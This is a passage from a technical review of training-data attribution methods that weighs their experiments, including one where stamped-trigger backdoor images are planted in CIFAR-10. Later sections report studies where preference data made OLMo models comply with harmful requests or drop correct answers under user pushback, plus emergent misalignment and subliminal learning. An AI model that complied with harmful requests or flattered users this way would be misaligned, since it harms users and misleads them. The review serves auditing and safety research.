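Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of their measure is the ordinary damped influence function, and that the next term involves the curvature of both losses. In the Gaussian regression model from earlier sections, this second term has a simple meaning. With half the squared error as the query's loss and $1/\sigma^2$ times half the squared error as the training loss, the covariance is

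$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_x, \ell_*) = \frac{e_*\, c\, e_x}{\sigma^2} + \frac{c^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Only the first term, the influence estimate, depends on the labels, which enter through the residuals. The second term is half the first-order estimate of how much the variance grows when the example is removed. To first order, it equals the information loss multiplied by $v(D)$. Bayesian influence therefore combines the shift in a prediction with the change in its uncertainty.

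The two-example model gives the following values when the second example is removed. The expected loss in the last row includes the variance of the prediction.

| | Withheld label is 1 | Withheld label is $-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | +0.037 | −0.333 |
| Bayesian influence, with sign reversed | +0.093 | −0.278 |
| Actual change in expected loss | +0.153 | −0.292 |

A different choice of behaviour could isolate the second effect. If $\phi$ is the squared deviation of the query's output from its average, then in the Gaussian model its covariance with a training loss is $c^2/\sigma^2$, the first-order growth in variance. Sampling could therefore estimate information loss for a real network without linearising the network. Kreer and colleagues do not test this.

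#### Accuracy and cost

Bayesian influence was about as accurate as EK-FAC in image classification. Kreer and colleagues retrained a ResNet-9 with two million parameters 100 times on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared predicted with actual losses on 10,000 test images. Bayesian influence did slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones, and EK-FAC was about five times faster. The results varied considerably between random seeds.

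The result for language was weaker. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, on random halves of 4,096 Wikipedia passages. The linear datamodelling score was 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for plain gradient similarity, but only 0.110 for Bayesian influence, even with the best settings from a wide search. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling from language models and expect better samplers to close it, but they haven't yet shown this.

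For larger models, the main advantage of Bayesian influence was speed. A comparison with EK-FAC on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters scored 400 passages against 18 queries using four GPUs. On the largest models, Bayesian influence was about 100 times faster, largely because EK-FAC first has to fit its approximation to the Hessian. EK-FAC only has to do this once, so the speed advantage would shrink with more queries or passages. The comparison measured only time and memory, not accuracy.

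The method is unsuitable for searching a whole corpus. With 2,000 samples, the program must run the model on every passage 2,000 times. A run without gradients takes about a third as much compute as a training pass, so scoring Chang and colleagues' entire corpus would take more than 300 times the compute used to train their model. Bayesian influence is more practical as a second step, after a faster method has produced a short list.

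It also has settings that affect what the score means. The strength $\gamma$ determines how far the sampled parameters can move, and the inverse temperature scales the training loss in much the same way as the observation noise does in the surrogate. In the speed test, the inverse temperature made the whole corpus count as only 30 examples. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose these values.

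The method doesn't require a converged model, because the sampled distribution exists for any set of parameters. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) uses this to estimate influence at successive checkpoints of a training run. The estimate can include passages the model hasn't yet seen, in which case it describes how the model would respond to them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the same measure to detect anomalies.

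### Selecting data by uncertainty with SIFT

For language models, the working method closest to greedy information gain is SIFT, which *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) introduced for choosing fine-tuning data. SIFT picks the passages that most reduce uncertainty about the response to a particular prompt. The model then takes one gradient step on each passage before it responds.

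SIFT represents every passage by an embedding $\phi(x)$, a list of 1,024 numbers from a separate text encoder, scaled to unit length. Its kernel is $k(x, x') = \phi(x)^\top \phi(x')$. After selecting a set $X$, SIFT measures the remaining uncertainty about the prompt $x_*$ by the surrogate's variance $v(X)$, with a setting $\lambda'$ in place of the observation noise $\sigma^2$. At each step, SIFT adds the passage that leaves the smallest variance, which is the exact greedy rule for information gain. Unlike the attribution method, it can choose the same passage more than once.

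Hübotter and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking for Michael Jordan's age and number of children. A search for the two most similar passages returns one with his age and one with his date of birth. SIFT returns his age and the number of his children. A larger $\lambda'$ makes SIFT favour relevance over diversity, and in the limit it keeps choosing the most similar passage.

#### Results on the Pile

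The experiments used the Pile, a text dataset with 210 million training sequences. Running the exact rule on all of them for every prompt would be slow, so a vector search first found the 200 nearest neighbours. SIFT then selected 50 of these, with $\lambda' = 0.01$. Selecting from 1,000 candidates added less than 5% to the computing time of nearest-neighbour search.

Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the data SIFT selected reduced its prediction error, measured in bits per byte, to 73.5% of its original value. Fine-tuning on the 50 nearest neighbours reduced it to 78.3%, and training repeatedly on the single nearest neighbour raised it to 133.3%. SIFT's advantage was largest on grant applications, where the error fell to 53.8%, compared with 84.9% for nearest neighbours. The two methods did not clearly differ on legal texts and mathematics problems. SIFT also outperformed nearest-neighbour search with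 Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters).

These results show that accounting for redundancy can help a language model in practice. They are also encouraging for greedy selection at low noise. SIFT did at least as well as nearest-neighbour search at every noise variance from $10^{-8}$ to 10, and it did well at 0.01, where the bound based on the submodularity ratio guarantees almost nothing.

The experiments also give some evidence that the variance is meaningful. Its square root had a correlation of about 0.4 with the model's error after fine-tuning, even though the embeddings came from a different model. Hübotter and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between predicted and true probabilities in terms of the same quantity, but the bound's multiplier grows so quickly with vocabulary size that the bound is of little numerical use for a real language model. The measured correlation is therefore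 the better evidence.

#### Past and future training

SIFT chooses data for future training rather than explaining past training. The passages it selects need not have been in the original training set. Its uncertainty starts at the same value for every prompt, whatever the model has already learned, and falls only as SIFT selects passages. A high-ranking passage is therefore useful to train on next, but it may have had no part in the model's original answer. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that, conversely, the examples that most influenced a model need not be the best ones to train it on next.

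An attribution method could still borrow SIFT's two-step search, using a vector index to shorten the list of training documents and then applying the exact rule for information gain with the model's own tangent features. The exact rule takes little compute for a few hundred candidates, so this would avoid the linear-response approximation.

The short list would limit what such a method can find. If a corpus has more than 200 near-copies of one passage, they could fill all 200 places and leave the exact rule with nothing different to choose. The first search would also discard suppressors, documents that are informative only in combination with others, because they may not resemble the query. Repeating the vector search with the residual query after each selection would help with both problems, but it would require one more search for every document chosen.

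## What the experiments found

Tailor and colleagues ran three kinds of test. They removed the examples each method ranked highest and retrained the model, they planted tampered images and counted how many each method found, and they trained new models on small selected sets. In each test, they compared greedy information loss, greedy information gain and approximate gain with random choice and four older methods: representation similarity, the gradient dot product, TRAK and EK-FAC influence. Every method could use only the final checkpoint of one trained model. They repeated the tests with several random seeds, usually five.

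### Removing examples and retraining

The removal test measures how many correct predictions a method can overturn by deleting training examples. For each query that the model classifies correctly, the method selects $M$ training examples with the same label as the query. Tailor and colleagues delete them, retrain the network from scratch and check whether it now misclassifies the query. If it doesn't, they try again with a larger $M$.

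| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Ten types of clothing | Ten types of object | Sentence pairs |
| Model | Two hidden layers, fully connected | ResNet-9 | BERT |
| Training examples | 15,000 | 50,000 | About 2,500 |
| Queries | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Examples removed | 50 to 300 | 200 to 1,200 | 20 to 120 |
| Largest removal, as a share of examples with that label | About 20% | 24% | About 10% |

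The retrained network starts from the same initial weights as the original and sees the data in the same order, which reduces the effect of chance. The test still takes a lot of computation, up to 600 training runs per method for each random seed on CIFAR-10.

On Fashion-MNIST, removing the training examples selected by any of the three information scores overturned substantially more predictions than removing those selected by any older method, and the gap widened as more examples were removed. EK-FAC influence came closest. The information scores also led on CIFAR-10, but their curves mostly overlap with TRAK's. On RTE, EK-FAC influence tended to lead for small removals, while exact information loss and gain caught up for larger ones. Approximate gain did worse than exact gain on RTE but still beat the remaining older methods.

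These are good results for scores that don't try to predict a change in the model's answer.

The results give less support to the definition of information loss. Loss is the only one of the three scores that directly describes a removal, which is what the experiments tested, but on CIFAR-10 it did best only for the largest removals. Gain did better for small and medium ones. On Fashion-MNIST, approximate gain was usually the best method and sometimes slightly outperformed exact gain, so the surrogate's uncertainty is at best a rough guide to which predictions will change.

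#### Candidates with the same label

Tailor and colleagues adapted the test from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), in which each method could choose from the whole training set. Tailor and colleagues restricted the choice to examples with the query's label because some methods already favour such examples.

The restriction probably helps the information scores more than the influence methods. Information scores have no sign, so without the restriction they could select an image that resembles the query but has a different label. Deleting that image would tend to strengthen the correct prediction. Influence scores have a sign that can mark such an image as harmful to the prediction, so an influence method can leave it in the data. Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction may amplify their results, but they don't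 report the test without it.

#### Missing comparisons

Two further comparisons would help explain the lead. One is with RelatIF, the normalised influence score described earlier. Like the information scores, it largely removes the effect of label errors, so including it would show how much of the improvement comes from ignoring them. The other is with a ranking of examples by their individual information scores, without greedy selection. At high observation noise, the two approaches select almost the same subset. Tailor and colleagues don't report the noise levels they used, so it is unclear whether accounting for redundancy contributed anything.

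Beating random choice is weaker evidence than it may seem, because even attribution scores from untrained networks consistently beat it in one test in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025).

### Finding planted backdoor examples

The backdoor test, unlike the removal test, uses predictions for which the responsible training examples are known in advance. Tailor and colleagues stamped a 3×3 black-and-white pattern, different for each class, in the corner of 50 CIFAR-10 training images per class, or 1% of the training set. They changed the label of every stamped image to the next class in the dataset's fixed order, so stamped cats were labeled "deer". The trained network gave stamped test images the wrong label almost every time, while its accuracy on normal images was unchanged.

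The queries were 100 stamped test images. For a stamped cat, the correct answers are the 50 stamped cats in the training set. Recall at 50 is the share of correct images that appear among a method's top 50 choices. The mean reciprocal rank is the average, over all queries, of one divided by the position of the first correct image, or zero if no correct image appears in the top 100.

| Method | Recall at 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
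|---|---|---|
| Information loss | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Information gain, exact | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Information gain, approximate | 0.974 | 0.998 |
| Representation similarity | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| EK-FAC influence | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |
| Random choice | 0.011 | 0.045 |

Information loss found every stamped image, but representation similarity missed fewer than one in 50 on average and did slightly better than both versions of gain. So the test doesn't show that attribution needs a measure of information, or even gradients.

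#### The number of candidates

The result for random choice suggests that the search was easier than finding 50 images among 50,000. Fifty random picks from the full training set would find an average of 0.1% of the stamped images, but the reported figure is 1.1%, close to the 1% expected from a pool of 5,000. The mean reciprocal rank also suggests a smaller pool, since random choice should score about 0.044 with 5,000 candidates and 0.005 with 50,000.

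This is an inference, because Tailor and colleagues don't state the size of the pool for this test. They say the set-up otherwise matches the CIFAR-10 removal test, in which candidates had to share the query's label. If the same rule applied here, the candidates for a stamped cat were the 4,950 real deer and 50 stamped cats labelled "deer". Images stamped with other patterns had other labels, so they would not have been in the pool.

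#### Why plain similarity works

In such a pool, the correct images show cats with the pattern, and the rest show deer without it. The network has to detect the pattern to call a stamped cat a deer and an ordinary cat a cat. Its last hidden layer therefore probably represents stamped cats similarly to one another and differently from real deer, and representation similarity compares that layer's activations.

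The influence methods probably did poorly because of the residuals. TRAK, for example, multiplies each training example's score by the residual $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the example's label. If $p$ is 0.999 for a stamped cat and 0.9 for an unusual photograph of a deer, the deer gets 100 times as much weight. A network that has learned the backdoor almost perfectly will have small residuals on the stamped images, so they will tend to rank low. Tailor and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the experiment on invented facts described earlier, in which replacing the loss with log-odds greatly improved retrieval.

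EK-FAC influence often ranked one stamped image near the top, as its mean reciprocal rank shows, but it found only about three of the 50. That might be enough for an engineer who already suspects tampering and inspects the first few results, though it would not be enough to remove the backdoor.

The greedy rule for information loss favours more copies of what it has already removed, while the rule for gain avoids them. This may explain why selecting by gain missed between one and two stamped images per query.

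### Selecting a small training set

The third test was whether a method can choose a coreset, a small set of CIFAR-10 training images from which a new ResNet-9 will learn well. Tailor and colleagues set aside 500 test images as queries, selected between 100 and 5,000 training images for them, and measured the new network's accuracy on the other 9,500 test images.

#### A rule for many queries

A coreset has to inform the model about all 500 queries at once, so the greedy rule for a single query doesn't apply directly. The natural extension is to minimise the joint entropy of the 500 latent predictions. Let $\mathbf{V}_A$ be their covariance matrix after the surrogate has learned from the chosen examples $A$, and let $\mathbf{c}_A(x)$ be the column of covariances between a candidate $x$ and each query. Adding the candidate changes the logarithm of the determinant of $\mathbf{V}_A$ by

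$$\ln \left( 1 - \frac{\mathbf{c}_A(x)^\top \mathbf{V}_A^{-1}\, \mathbf{c}_A(x)}{\sigma^2 + v_A(x)} \right),$$

and the joint entropy by half that amount. To make the search faster, Tailor and colleagues replace $\mathbf{V}_A^{-1}$ with the identity matrix, which ignores relationships between queries. The rule then becomes

$$\arg\max_{x \in D \setminus A} \frac{\sum_q c_{A,q}(x)^2}{\sigma^2 + v_A(x)},$$

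where $c_{A,q}(x)$ is the candidate's covariance with query $q$. The approximate version drops the denominator, as it does for a single query.

Each term of the sum, divided by the denominator, is the amount by which the candidate reduces the variance of one prediction. The rule is therefore also the exact greedy rule for reducing the total variance of the predictions.

The two goals differ when queries overlap. Suppose two queries share the same latent value and a third has an independent one, all with variance 1, and the noise variance is also 1. A training example that measures either value provides 0.35 nats of information about the three predictions jointly. Under the working rule, the example that measures the shared value scores 1 and the other scores 0.5, because the shared value counts once for each query that depends on it. This weighting is probably an advantage when the aim is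 average accuracy, since common kinds of image deserve more attention than rare ones.

The older methods have no rule for handling many queries at once, so Tailor and colleagues averaged each training image's scores over the 500 queries and took the images with the highest averages.

#### Results and class balance

With 500 images, or 1% of the training set, the new networks reached the following accuracies:

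| Selection method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Information gain | 35.3% |
| Random choice | 30.8% |
| EK-FAC influence | 23.2% |
| TRAK | 15.7% |

Selecting 1,000 images by information gain gave 44.2%, compared with 40.8% for random choice. Exact gain was the best method at almost every set size, and approximate gain followed closely, especially for larger sets. Interpolating between the two results for random choice suggests that 500 images selected by gain were about as useful as 680 random ones.

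Every older attribution method did worse than random choice, mostly because they selected too many images from some classes and too few from others. When Tailor and colleagues required equal numbers from each class, all four improved substantially. The best of them often outperformed information loss, but both versions of gain still did better. The older methods' very low scores therefore reflect the averaging procedure more than their ability to recognise useful images within a class.

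The comparison with random choice also leaves out the value of the queries. The selection methods in this experiment use the labels of 500 test images, which random choice doesn't need. Someone with 500 labelled images could add them to 500 random training images instead. The result for 1,000 random images suggests that this would give an accuracy of about 41%, higher than the 35.3% from the 500 images selected by gain. Gain would be more useful if the queries could not serve as training data, or if one set of queries had to guide the selection of a much larger training set.

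#### Why loss and gain suit different tasks

Information loss did markedly worse than gain in this test, even though it was the best method for finding backdoors. This is because a coreset must be informative without the rest of the data, which is what gain measures. Loss measures the information that the remaining data cannot replace, but there are no remaining data when a model is trained only on the coreset.

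In the earlier example with three training points, a model given the pair with the highest information loss at low noise would be trained on the same point twice.

### Tuning and the fairness of the comparison

The rule that every method must use one final checkpoint is reasonable if it reflects what an outside user would have, but it puts some older methods at a disadvantage. TRAK is meant to average scores over several models trained on different random subsets. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reports its accuracy on two CIFAR-10 classes as a linear datamodelling score of 0.096 with one model and 0.203 with five, although some other settings also differed. Bae and colleagues found that averaging over ten models greatly improved TRAK, EK-FAC influence and their own method.

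TRAK almost matched the information scores in the CIFAR-10 removal test using only one model, so it might have beaten them with an ensemble. An ensemble might also improve the information scores, but Tailor and colleagues did not try this.

#### How the noise level was chosen

Tailor and colleagues helped the information scores by tuning the observation noise for each one. For the removal test, they judged each noise value by the change in the classifier's margin on 25 queries from a separate half of the test set. They describe no similar tuning for the older methods, and for EK-FAC influence they set the damping term with a standard rule of thumb.

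Measuring the change in margin appears to require retraining the network after each removal. With 25 queries and three repeats, that is 75 training runs per noise level. If the grid has one noise level per power of ten, or 13 in all, tuning one information score takes 975 runs, far more than the five to 20 models in Park and colleagues' TRAK ensembles for CIFAR-10. Once tuned, the information score needs only the final model.

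Using separate queries prevents the tuning from fitting the particular images in the test, but the tuning still favours settings that do well in a removal test, which may partly explain the information scores' lead. Tailor and colleagues tuned the noise for the coreset test in a similar way, using sets of 500 images. They don't describe separate tuning for the backdoor test, so they presumably used the value from the CIFAR-10 removal test.

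#### The sensitivity of older methods to settings

Besides the threefold effect of damping described earlier, Wang and colleagues' 2025 study of hyperparameter sensitivity found that settings interact. TRAK did poorly with 8,192 sketch dimensions and little damping, but with enough damping it did better at that size than with a smaller sketch. Wang and colleagues list zero as TRAK's default damping. Tailor and colleagues used TRAK with 4,096 or 20,480 dimensions and don't mention damping, so TRAK may have performed well below its best in their experiments.

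Attribution quality also depends on the choice of checkpoint, and always using the final one is itself a choice. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, a checkpoint from the fifth epoch worked best for a network trained on handwritten digits but worked poorly for a ResNet-9 on two CIFAR-10 classes. Longer training sometimes made attribution worse, and they could not explain why.

Wang and colleagues also offer a way to choose the damping $\lambda$ without retraining. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the gradient of the output at a query and $\mathbf{F}$ the average outer product of the training loss gradients. They compute

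$$\xi(\lambda) = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1 t_3}}, \qquad t_k = \mathbf{g}^\top (\mathbf{F} + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-k}\, \mathbf{F}\, \mathbf{g},$$

average it over a set of queries and pick the $\lambda$ that brings the average closest to 0.5. The quantity $\xi$ always lies between 0 and 1. It comes from a condition under which more damping would still improve the accuracy of influence functions, but the value of 0.5 is a rule of thumb. Across six combinations of data, model and sketch size, the chosen damping was generally good and often close to the best, both for influence functions and for TRAK.

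This method would have tuned the older methods with little compute. The observation noise plays a similar role to damping, so a version of the method might also work for the information scores, but Tailor and colleagues do not propose one. Without one, their tuning procedure is impractical for any model that takes too much compute to retrain hundreds of times.

### The linear datamodelling score

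Tailor and colleagues don't report the linear datamodelling score, the standard test in much of the recent literature. Park and colleagues introduced it to check whether attribution scores can predict the results of training on different data.

In symbols, let $S_1, \dots, S_m$ be the random training subsets, all of the same size, $f_j$ the output at the query of the model trained on $S_j$, and $\tau_i$ the attribution score of training example $i$. The linear datamodelling score is

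$$\rho\left( (f_1, \dots, f_m),\; \Big(\sum_{i \in S_1} \tau_i,\, \dots,\, \sum_{i \in S_m} \tau_i\Big) \right),$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation. The final figure is an average over queries.

Suppose three training examples have scores of 3, 1 and $-2$. Adding the scores gives the three possible pairs predicted values of 4, 1 and $-1$. If the models trained on those pairs give outputs of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 in the same order, the predicted ranking has the highest pair right but the other two reversed, and the rank correlation is 0.5.

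The computation the test requires doesn't explain why it is missing. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough, and the same models can be reused for every query and attribution method. The removal test, by contrast, needs new training runs for each method.

A better reason is that the score suits methods that add up signed attribution values. Information loss has no sign, so adding up its values would count a harmful example as a helpful one. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) also notes that the score neglects joint effects. Even so, *Daunce* (2025), which also bases attribution on uncertainty, reports the score.

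Tailor and colleagues could have avoided the additivity problem by calculating the information gain of each whole subset and correlating it with the retrained models' outputs. Information gain's lack of a sign would still be a handicap. Comparing the surrogate's variance with the spread of retrained networks, which they did not do, as noted earlier, would match their definition more closely.

The linear datamodelling score has its own sources of error. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that all queries share each training run, so the errors from training randomness are correlated and averaging over more queries doesn't fully remove them. In Bae and colleagues' experiments, every method's scores fell sharply when the subsets lacked only one training example, because a single example has such a small effect.

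The linear datamodelling score and the removal test can also rank methods differently. On CIFAR-10, Bae and colleagues' method found the most damaging removals, but with ensembles of ten models it did not have the highest score. Success in the removal test therefore doesn't guarantee that a method would predict the effects of other changes to the data.

No one seems to have independently replicated Tailor and colleagues' experiments yet. The lead on Fashion-MNIST and the backdoor results are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them, but one group chose the datasets, candidate pools and settings for both.

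## What the attributions can and cannot show about safety and interpretability

Tailor and colleagues argue that tracing predictions to training data makes machine learning more transparent. They expect it to help with risks to safety, privacy and fairness, and with detecting plagiarised or memorised material, and they offer their own scores as a foundation for auditing. Only one of their experiments, the search for backdoor images, tests a use of this kind. For attribution to support a safety audit, four things have to be true:

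- the examples that the method returns caused the behaviour;
- a person who reads them can see why the model behaves as it does;
- the auditor has the training data;
- if the search finds nothing suspicious, there is nothing to find.

Several groups tested parts of this argument on language models in 2025 and 2026. They ranked training data by influence functions, gradient similarity or the network's internal activations, and none used information loss or information gain.

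### Whether the returned examples caused the behaviour

The most direct check is to change the examples that a method ranks highest, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) did this for OLMo 2 7B, an open-source language model. After pretraining, its developers trained it on example responses and then by direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which each training example is a prompt with one response to prefer and one to avoid. Before DPO, the model almost always refused a harmful request followed by a harmless instruction, such as "no more than 50 words", but afterwards it sometimes complied.

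Xiao and Aranguri represented each of the 378,341 preference pairs by the difference between the network's average activations on the two responses. They represented the unwanted behaviour in the same way, using harmful and harmless responses to 150 prompts, and ranked the pairs by cosine similarity to it. For comparison, they ranked the pairs with LESS, a gradient similarity method, and with a language model that rated how toxic each response was. They then removed the top pairs, or swapped their preferred and rejected responses, and retrained. The table shows how often the retrained models responded harmfully to 120 test prompts, compared with 7.63% for the model trained on the original data.

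| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.78% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradient similarity (LESS) | 3.75% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity rating | 3.48% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Activation similarity | 5.13% | 2.86% | 1.66% |

Removing less than 1% of the data more than halved the harmful rate when the pairs were selected by gradient similarity or the toxicity rating, which is good evidence that those pairs helped cause the behaviour. However, swapping 30,000 random pairs also cut the rate by a third, so the ranking doesn't account for the whole effect of swapping. The published error margins cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. Removing 12,000 random pairs gave a harmful rate of 8.18%, higher than with no removal, so differences of about a percentage point between methods may be due to chance.

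Attribution can also find differences that a content filter misses. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 unrelated questions. A judge model rated about 45% of the responses as misaligned. They ranked the training examples by EK-FAC influence, removed a fifth of them and retrained with 12 different random seeds:

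| Examples removed | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | About 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | Almost 55% |

Every example in this dataset was bad advice, but some contributed much more to the misalignment than others. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, was worse than the attributions at identifying those examples. Removing the examples it rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

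The increase to almost 55% depends on a signed score. Paulo and colleagues gave aligned and misaligned responses opposite signs when they computed influence, so the bottom of their ranking contains examples that work against misalignment. An information ranking instead puts examples irrelevant to the query at the bottom, and it could put examples that strongly oppose the behaviour at the top, next to those that strongly promote it.

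Two studies from 2025 looked for small numbers of unsafe examples among harmless ones. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, added 97 unsafe conversations to a training set of about 41,800, or 0.23%. They report the proportion as below 0.025%, which doesn't match their counts. Ranking examples by gradient similarity to a whole harmful response worked badly, because most of the words in a long response are ordinary. Instead, they used a classifier to shortlist fewer than 200 training examples, checked these by hand and searched for others with similar gradients. This improved a standard measure of detection by up to 7.5% over the best existing detector, and retraining without the detected examples made the model safer. But the procedure requires an auditor who has already found some of the unsafe data. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark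 for attribution in language models, includes a smaller test of the same idea. In one setting, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest improved safety more than removing 30 chosen by WildGuard.

#### A control for gradient size

An attribution method can score well on a test without finding the cause of a behavior. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a 1.5-billion-parameter model's habit of responding to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". During the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, some responses containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus reward. The attribution methods had to find those responses.

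The best gradient methods reached a precision of about 0.4, more than four times chance. But ranking by gradient size alone, regardless of behaviour, did as well or better in two of three training runs. This is because the model learned only from differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, and the bonus created such differences. A large gradient therefore showed that the model had learned something at that step, but not which response it had learned the habit from.

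This first test stored one gradient per step, so it could not distinguish between responses within a step. Nautiyal also tested individual responses, and the results varied between runs. At one checkpoint, the probability of ranking a response with the habit above one without it was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. With newly generated responses from the same checkpoint, the probability fell to 0.53.

The habit did have a cause that an attribution method could have found. In an earlier and very similar set-up, retraining without the rewarded responses reduced the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random responses had no effect. Nautiyal's study is a single-author preprint about one small model, but its control, a comparison with gradient size alone, is easy to copy. That control would be particularly useful for information gain at high observation noise, which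 favours examples with long feature vectors, but Tailor and colleagues do not report it.

### The same requests with opposite answers

The swapped preference pairs make a good test case for information scores, because the text stays the same and only the preferred answer changes. Suppose a training pair contains a harmful request $q$, a response $a$ that complies and a response $b$ that refuses. If the data prefer compliance, the natural output for the surrogate is the model's margin in favour of that response:

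$$g = \ln p(a \mid q) - \ln p(b \mid q).$$

Swapping the preference changes the output to $-g$. The tangent features are the gradient of the output, so they change from $\phi$ to $-\phi$. The surrogate's variance depends on a training example only through the outer product $\phi \phi^\top$, and

$$(-\phi)(-\phi)^\top = \phi \phi^\top.$$

For a given trained network, information loss and information gain are therefore the same for the harmful and harmless versions of the pair, for every subset and every query. An auditor with the network and all the text would get the same ranking with or without the record of which responses were preferred.

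Retraining shows how much that record matters. In the study of OLMo 2, swapping 30,000 preferences reduced harmful responses from 7.63% to 1.66%. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference in how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. OLMo 3 7B did so 35% of the time after training on one set of preference pairs, and 0.6% after training on the same pairs with every preference reversed.

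Ordinary fine-tuning is slightly different because each prompt has only one response. If the surrogate's features are gradients of the log-odds of the actual words, a refusal and a compliant response have different features and usually different scores, but you can't tell from the scores which response is harmful. The scores would again be equal if the two sets of features pointed in exactly opposite directions.

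An auditor can recover the direction of an example's effect, which the scores omit. When an example is removed, the shift in the surrogate's prediction depends on the example's residual and on quantities already computed for its information loss, so a program could report the size and direction of the shift next to each score with almost no extra computation. For a set of examples, it could subtract the surrogate's prediction without the set from its prediction with all the data. Tailor and colleagues do not propose this, but without it, someone has to read the answers in the returned examples to know whether they encouraged the behaviour.

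### Planted triggers, memorised text and false beliefs

Information scores are better suited to finding training examples that share distinctive features, such as a backdoor trigger, with a query. In the backdoor test, information loss found every stamped image.

Attribution is also promising for studying memorised text. If a model recites a private letter, an auditor can use the letter as the query, which is a suitable choice because no other query gives a training example a higher score than its own input does. Ye and colleagues relate this kind of measure to differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one record can change a program's output. The guarantee covers the worst possible record and query, whereas a score for one record can estimate how exposed that record is.

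Information gain is probably the better score for text that appears many times in the training data, because each copy keeps a high gain even though the others can replace it.

A high score of either kind means only that the examples made the surrogate more certain. Nine web pages that repeat a wrong date reduce its uncertainty as much as nine pages with the same features that give the correct date. When the model answers a question about a historical event, a high-scoring page could therefore be the source of an error or of a correct answer. A high score also does not suggest that a page is dangerous, so a safety audit has to judge truth and harm separately from the score.

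### From a list of examples to an explanation

In the best cases, the returned examples explain the behaviour and suggest a remedy. When Xiao and Aranguri read the pairs that their method ranked highest, they found harmful requests where the response labelled as preferred complied and the rejected one refused. The dataset's developers had generated responses with 20 different language models and graded them with GPT-4o, which had sometimes graded compliance with a harmful request above refusal. This explained why swapping the preferred and rejected labels might work.

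The list also helped trace the problem to how the data was produced. Some of the 20 models had written far more of the top-ranked preferred responses than others. Removing all the pairs from the four most over-represented models reduced the harmful rate to 1.17% without lowering the retrained model's score on a math test. Swapping 30,000 individual pairs had lowered that score from 72.5% to about 68%.

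Paulo and colleagues could find influential examples but could not explain why they were influential. They asked a language model to rate the bad advice for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlation was only moderate. Choosing training data by these ratings changed the rate of misalignment less than choosing it by influence.

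Influence also varied between models. For advice about cars, different models' rankings of examples by influence usually correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Rankings from the same model trained with different random seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. An example's influence therefore depends partly on the model, so a person may not be able to explain it by reading the example.

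A list of training examples can also mislead when the examples resemble the query in irrelevant ways. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fine-tuned model whose response encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions linked this response to training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. Information scores may have the same weakness, because they too start from the model's output on one query.

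#### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is the hardest case for explanation by example. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a second model on the remaining numbers. The second model also acquired the trait. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

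Here, an attribution could be correct and still explain nothing to a reader, because the number sequences that caused the preference for owls contain no visible reference to owls. An auditor could confirm the cause by retraining without the sequences, but the useful evidence would be the record of which model generated them.

It is unclear whether information scores would rank the sequences highly, and no published test appears to settle the question. The trait passes through the particular numbers that the first model chose, and an ordinary model could respond to the same prompts with harmless ones. With fixed features, the surrogate would treat the numbers as labels and ignore the difference between the chosen numbers and harmless ones. Log-odds features depend on the chosen numbers, so they might carry some of the signal, but probably only a little in each sequence.

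### Access to the training data

Attribution is easiest for the company that trained the model because it has the data, the checkpoints and the means to retrain. Ranking the data can take little computation. Xiao and Aranguri estimate that their activation method would cost $30 for the full OLMo 2 preference dataset, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the toxicity ratings.

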